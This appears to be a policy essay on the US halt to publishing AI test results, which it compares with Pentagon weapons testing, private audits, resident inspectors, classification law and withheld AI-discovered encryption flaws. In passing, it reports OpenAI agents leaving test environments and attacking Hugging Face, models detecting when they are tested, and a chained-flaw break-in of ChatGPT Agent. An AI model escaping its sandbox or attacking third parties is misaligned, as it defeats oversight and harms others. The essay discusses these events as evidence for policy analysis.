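The United States both gains and loses less by not publishing its tests because Britain publishes its own. Chinese engineers and American researchers can both read UK AISI's reports for an independent estimate of what American models can do. To keep such findings from rivals, the US government would have to persuade the British government to stop publishing too, or persuade American companies to stop giving British testers access.

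The new framework could restrict that access even if nobody intends it to. British testers will have less time to find faults before the model is released if they have to wait until the American officials' 30 days are over and the developer doesn't move its release date. The White House hasn't named the partners or described when each one gets access, so it is unclear whether this has happened.

### Effects by November 2026

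Most obviously, the public has lost a source of independent comparisons. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro had shown a much longer lag than the developer's own tests. For later Chinese models, readers have had to rely more on developers, foreign institutes and private evaluators.

There is no public evidence that the halt has left more faults uncorrected in American models. CAISI can still report faults to developers privately, and UK AISI does so too. Developers may have less reason to fix a fault quickly when nobody will publish it, as software companies did before researchers began publicising flaws, but nobody has published figures on repair times since June.

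Other developers are more likely to lose out, because a published jailbreak can lead several companies to check for the same weakness. If CAISI tells only the company whose model it tested, the others may not check. CAISI could warn other developers confidentially, but a company that doesn't partner with the government might not hear about it.

Publication didn't depend entirely on the government. OpenAI and METR both issued detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks. But Protect Democracy argues that the researchers studying the incident can't tell whether the government's framework tests for the same kind of failure. They might be duplicating the government's work, or assuming that it covered a danger officials had never considered.

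CAISI has also lost staff this year. The ban on publishing could have contributed, since scientists often want to publish, and those in the American nuclear programme complained about similar limits. But three changes of leadership and a small budget are also reasons to leave, and nobody has reported how many of those who left cited secrecy.

There is no evidence yet that the halt has slowed a rival. Distillation, for example, doesn't depend on test reports. If test reports had been guiding Chinese investment, the effect of losing them would take many months to appear and would be hard to separate from the effects of changes in chip supplies or funding.

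Any harm to American research would also take time to appear. In Daniel Gross's study of wartime patents, the loss of later inventions appeared mainly three or four years after the original ones. AI research moves much faster, but a halt that began in June could hardly have produced a measurable change by November. CAISSI's records could provide an earlier indication, since they should show how many faults it reported to developers before and after June, how quickly the developers fixed them, and whether the same faults later appeared in other companies' models.

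## Outside testing without publication: weapons, AI models and encryption

CAISI can still test American AI models and warn their developers in private. The Pentagon has tested weapons in a similar way for four decades, through an office that publishes some of its findings and gives the rest only to officials and legislators. Its record helps show whether a country can find faults in its technology without revealing them to rivals.

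### The Pentagon's testing office

Until the 1980s each American armed service judged its own weapons. After a government panel criticised this in 1970, the services separated their testers from their developers, but both groups still answered to the same generals and admirals, who usually wanted to buy the weapon. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, over the Pentagon's objections. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a weapon in conditions close to combat. The US Navy never tested its magnetic exploder this way before 1941.

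The president nominates the director, and the Senate must confirm the choice. The services still run the tests, but the director approves the test plans for major weapons, and the manufacturer's employees can take part only if they would also work with the weapon in a war. Before a service moves to full production, the director must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is fit for combat. The director can send this report to the defence secretary and Congress without anyone else's approval. The secretary can add comments, and can buy the weapon even if the report is unfavourable.

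One of the office's first cases was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on a tank chassis, which the Army had already started buying. It did poorly in tests in 1985, and the defence secretary cancelled it that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion. In November 2000 the director, Philip Coyle, reported that the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, was too unreliable for service. The next month a V-22 crashed after a hydraulic leak and a software fault, killing four Marines. The Pentagon put off full production for almost five years, probably at least as much because of the crash as because of Coyle's report.

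Many of the office's findings are of little use to an enemy. In January 2021 it published figures showing that the electromagnetic catapult on the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* had failed about once in every 181 launches, against the Navy's target of once in 4,166. These figures would interest a rival navy, but it couldn't use them to make the catapult fail more often. An enemy can, however, exploit a hole in a ship's computer network, and the office normally classifies the details of such weaknesses.

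Private reports of cyber weaknesses have often not led to repairs. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development. One two-person team got into a weapon's computers in an hour and had full control of them in a day. In another programme, managers had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test. The public report showed Congress that telling the people in charge of a weapon was not enough, and China could hardly use it because the GAO did not name the weapons.

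Since January 2022 the testing office has also produced a fuller edition of its annual report for officials and legislators only. The extra material isn't classified, but the Pentagon considers it too sensitive for the public. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the public was losing details about troubled programmes such as the F-35 fighter. Legislators still receive those details, so somebody outside the Pentagon can act on them. But they can't easily quote the restricted edition in public, and public embarrassment is one of their main ways of getting the Pentagon to fix something.

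In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. The salaries of 48 people would account for only a small part of that, so most of the saving would presumably come from cutting contractors who helped plan tests and analyse results.

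The office was overseeing more than 200 programmes, over four for each remaining employee, though Hegseth may be right that some of its work duplicated what the services already did. The cut also came just as the Pentagon was buying more AI. In December 2024 it had issued a manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and in July 2025 it gave four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. A developer can retrain an AI system after it has passed a test, so it needs retesting more often than a gun does. If the office can't do that retesting, the services will again be judging their own purchases.

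The office was designed to expose what Kantrowitz called "cherished" errors, meaning those that powerful people protect. It could do this even if an admiral objected, but it had much less protection from the secretary, who issued a memorandum cutting the office in half.

### Confidential auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that private auditors examine the leading AI companies. The auditors would interview staff and study a model's internals, its training, and how the company allocates computing power and makes safety decisions. Only a few auditors would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could summarise anything too secret for outsiders to read, though METR found that its own AI assistant made mistakes when analysing OpenAI's records.

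Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. The second gives auditors more access and requires them to trust the company less, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet, so for the next few years a company that wanted to hide a fault from its auditors might well succeed.

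The main weakness of the proposal is that the company would normally choose and pay its auditor. Financial auditing has the same problem. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed in a fraud that Andersen had failed to stop. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. The proposal also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but should not unduly influence the conclusions.

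Directors and executives would receive the full report, and sometimes a regulator would too. Everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version, from which rivals would learn little. But the first people to hear of a fault would be those who have to pay to fix it, as in the weapons programme that fixed one in 20 weaknesses.

American accounting law offers a partial answer to this. After Enron, Congress created a board to inspect accounting firms, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. When the accounting board criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism secret for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm hasn't dealt with it by then. This gives the firm a reason to fix problems, and those it fixes in time stay secret. But 12 months would be far too long for a jailbreak, and publishing a fault that nobody can repair would harm users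 as well as the company.

### Secure test facilities

Testers also need a secure setup that prevents them from copying the model and the developer from copying their questions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list secure access for independent testers among the research priorities of the Singapore Consensus, partly because models are increasingly able to detect tests. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The Singapore Consensus argues that companies and countries competing to build more capable AI still share an interest in research on managing its risks, at least where that research doesn't involve sensitive intellectual property.

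One method uses a chip with a sealed section that even the computer's owner can't look into. The developer sends in an encrypted model and the tester sends in encrypted questions. The chip decrypts both inside the sealed section, runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed to share. It also produces a signed record of the program it ran, so each side can check that the other hasn't substituted a different one. UK AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit group OpenMined have tried this with GPT-2 standing in for a secret model. A frontier model is thousands of times larger and needs many chips working together, which is harder to seal.

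Sealed chips suit a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended attack. CAISI broke into ChatGPT Agent by combining two flaws that had looked harmless with a third technique, and no list drawn up in advance would have included that combination. People probably have to do this kind of work in the developer's offices, improvising as they go. Even with a sealed chip, the two sides would still have to settle in a contract who chooses the testers and who learns the result.

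### Government evaluators inside companies

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. None was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

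The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

Resident evaluators would solve the problem of companies choosing their own testers. They might also have noticed OpenAI's agents leaving their test environments in the weeks before the agents attacked Hugging Face. But the evaluators would work for a regulator under the president, and the White House removed one CAISI director after four days. Companies could also gradually win them over, since people who spend years in an office tend to adopt the views of those around them.

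The United States already has resident inspectors in nuclear power and banking, but the two industries' regulators handle disclosure differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every working nuclear power plant and moves them after some years so that they don't get too close to the operators. It publishes their safety findings but withholds the details of security weaknesses, which a saboteur could use. Bank examiners keep nearly all their findings secret, because news that a bank is weak can lead depositors to withdraw their money and make the bank fail.

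Confidential bank examinations failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. At the time, the bank had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve examiners, about three times as many as similar banks. The examiners had seen that it was poorly run, but they were slow to force it to change, and depositors and investors didn't know about the warnings. Publishing them might have caused the run on the bank sooner, or it might have frightened the managers into acting while the bank was still sound.

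Most AI faults are more like the nuclear ones. Evaluators could immediately publish a report that a model often misleads its users, but they should withhold instructions for a working jailbreak until the developer fixes the flaw. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could replace some of the pressure on developers that secrecy removes. A developer that ignored an evaluator's private warning would struggle to defend itself in court, provided that the injured person's lawyers could obtain the warning.

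### How far the government can classify research

All these arrangements depend on the developer or the tester agreeing to keep quiet. American law makes it difficult for the government to silence people who haven't agreed. The classification rules in Executive Order 13526 apply only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. They also forbid officials to classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security. A theorem that a company proves with its own money and computers normally wouldn't be covered. Atomic energy is the main exception, because Congress made information about it secret from the moment it is created.

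Courts have hardly tested even that exception against the constitution's protection of free speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War, and held that the government must meet a heavy burden before a court will block a publication. But in 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its writer had used unclassified sources and interviews. Six months later a Wisconsin newspaper printed a similar account by somebody else, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

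Cryptographers have had the same dispute with the government. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using arms export rules to require licences for publications on cryptography was unconstitutional. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. An appeal panel ruled for him 2–1 in 1999, but the full court agreed to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became binding.

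The government has more freedom if it avoids banning publication. It can make secrecy a condition of a contract or security clearance, which binds the people who sign. It can also try to restrict what a company's model will do for customers. That looks more like regulating a product, but courts have yet to settle how far free speech protects the use of an AI model.

The government can also ask a company to restrict outside scrutiny. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed, in a case involving the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing others' speech. Requests are still legal, but an AI company that had recently lost two products for 18 days under an export order might not feel free to refuse.

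### The encryption findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They wrote that the weaknesses were mathematical, posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which NIST chose to resist attack by future quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

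Little information about the discovery is public. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels and wouldn't name the algorithms. A second government's experts have therefore vouched for the finding, but the academics who would normally check it have not been able to.

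How much that matters depends on the kind of attack. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the key. An attack that only makes codebreaking somewhat faster is harder to check. A computer can verify the proof, but an expert still has to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

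Anthropic doesn't withhold all such work. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it published in July, describes two attacks that its Mythos Preview model helped to find. One broke a weaker version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES. Neither endangered any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the main post-quantum standards. The attack they describe would need a quantum computer far beyond anything that exists. The company seems to publish when nobody depends on the weak method and to hold back when many people do, which is sensible.

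However, the secrecy immediately created a risk of misunderstanding. The NSA's warning on 2 December didn't identify the weak algorithms, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected it with the lattice papers published two days earlier. Readers could have concluded that the new standards were weak and put off adopting them, when the NSA wanted them adopted faster. Whitehouse corrected this a day later, and the companies did so on 5 December.

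### The pause in research

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed people in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story. Google's work stopped in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic paused in October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, was less sure that every company had complied. He reported that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work, and that the NSA already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them.

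The NSA was also considering lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the agency would see any significant codebreaking result first, and companies would limit what customers could do. Geo News could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA would in effect choose the testers through the clearances and learn of faults first. Codebreaking is also part of the agency's job, and it kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about 16 years.

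In this case, though, the NSA has acted more like a defender. VandeHei reports that it issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected. The warning prompts foreign governments to change their encryption too, so the NSA gave up some future intelligence by issuing it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing it down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose a dangerous finding carefully and give defenders time. But she argues that a mathematical discovery won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause at home doesn't stop an adversary from making it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption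 products, and the article mentions the company. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement, which announced no pause.

I find her distinction persuasive for a reason specific to this moment.

Governments and companies are about to replace much of the world's encryption, but the laboratories best equipped to look for weaknesses in the replacements have stopped doing so. Willison (2026) quotes an argument from July, before the pause, that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people are still choosing and installing the new methods. Otto reported that the November papers left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the long-term mathematics of the two lattice standards. If those standards have a serious flaw, finding it now would cost much less than finding it in 2030.

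The pause also reduces whatever lead the Americans have. A source in Geo News said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of the lead in this field, if Chinese researchers kept working. But the 90 days refers to models' general abilities, and a laboratory that is 90 days behind overall may be much further behind in cryptography, or may not be working on it at all.

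### What the delay can protect

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, devised a test for the danger from quantum computers that also applies here. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years until its owner switches to new encryption, and *z* the years until an enemy has a working attack. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, an enemy can record messages now and read some of them while they still need to be secret.

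Withholding the method increases the time until adversaries can break the encryption (*z*), and switching sooner reduces the time before the switch (*y*), but neither changes how long messages must stay secret (*x*). The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Suppose diplomatic messages must stay secret for ten years and their sender switches in six months. To protect every message sent before the switch, withholding the method would have to delay adversaries for ten and a half years, and it seems unlikely to delay them that long.

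The delay is more useful for things that only have to be secure when they are used, such as the digital signature on a software update. For these, *x* is close to zero, so the secret has to last only until the owner switches. For Anthropic and OpenAI that means mid-2027. The US government's deadline for its own systems is 2030. Otto reports that an executive order moved it up from 2035. DiMolfetta adds that some equipment on sale today may never be possible to secure. No delay would be long enough for the owners of such equipment unless they replaced it.

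If the discoveries date from about the beginning of October, a rival 90 days behind would reach them around the end of the year, well before the two companies have finished switching. A rival eight months behind, which was CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, would reach them in June 2027, at about the time the companies finish. Both dates are long before the federal deadline. The two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, although their statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same ones. The published rediscovery rates for software flaws are little help, because they come from people searching without models like these.

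The announcement makes rediscovery more likely, because foreign laboratories now know that such a search can succeed. The governments could hardly have avoided this, since nobody would hurry to replace their encryption without a reason. A rival could get the method faster by stealing it than by repeating the search, and the companies are largely responsible for their own security.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's proposed rules would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He is probably right over ten years, but a monopoly can last the six months that a well-run company needs to change its encryption. GCHQ kept one on public-key methods for more than three years without anyone noticing.

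To judge the delay later, people will need to know when each company made its discovery, when it told the government and when someone else found the same thing. The delay will have worked if most important systems had switched by the first rediscovery. The companies could make their dates trustworthy by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of their findings now. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone confirm years later that the document hasn't changed. The companies have not announced a fingerprint or a date for releasing their methods.

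The harm from the pause will be harder to establish. If researchers abroad find a flaw in one of the new standards in 2027, people can reasonably ask whether the American laboratories would have found it first without the pause. A lack of known attacks would be weaker evidence of security than it seems, because a spy agency that decrypts recorded messages on its own computers leaves no trace on anyone else's.
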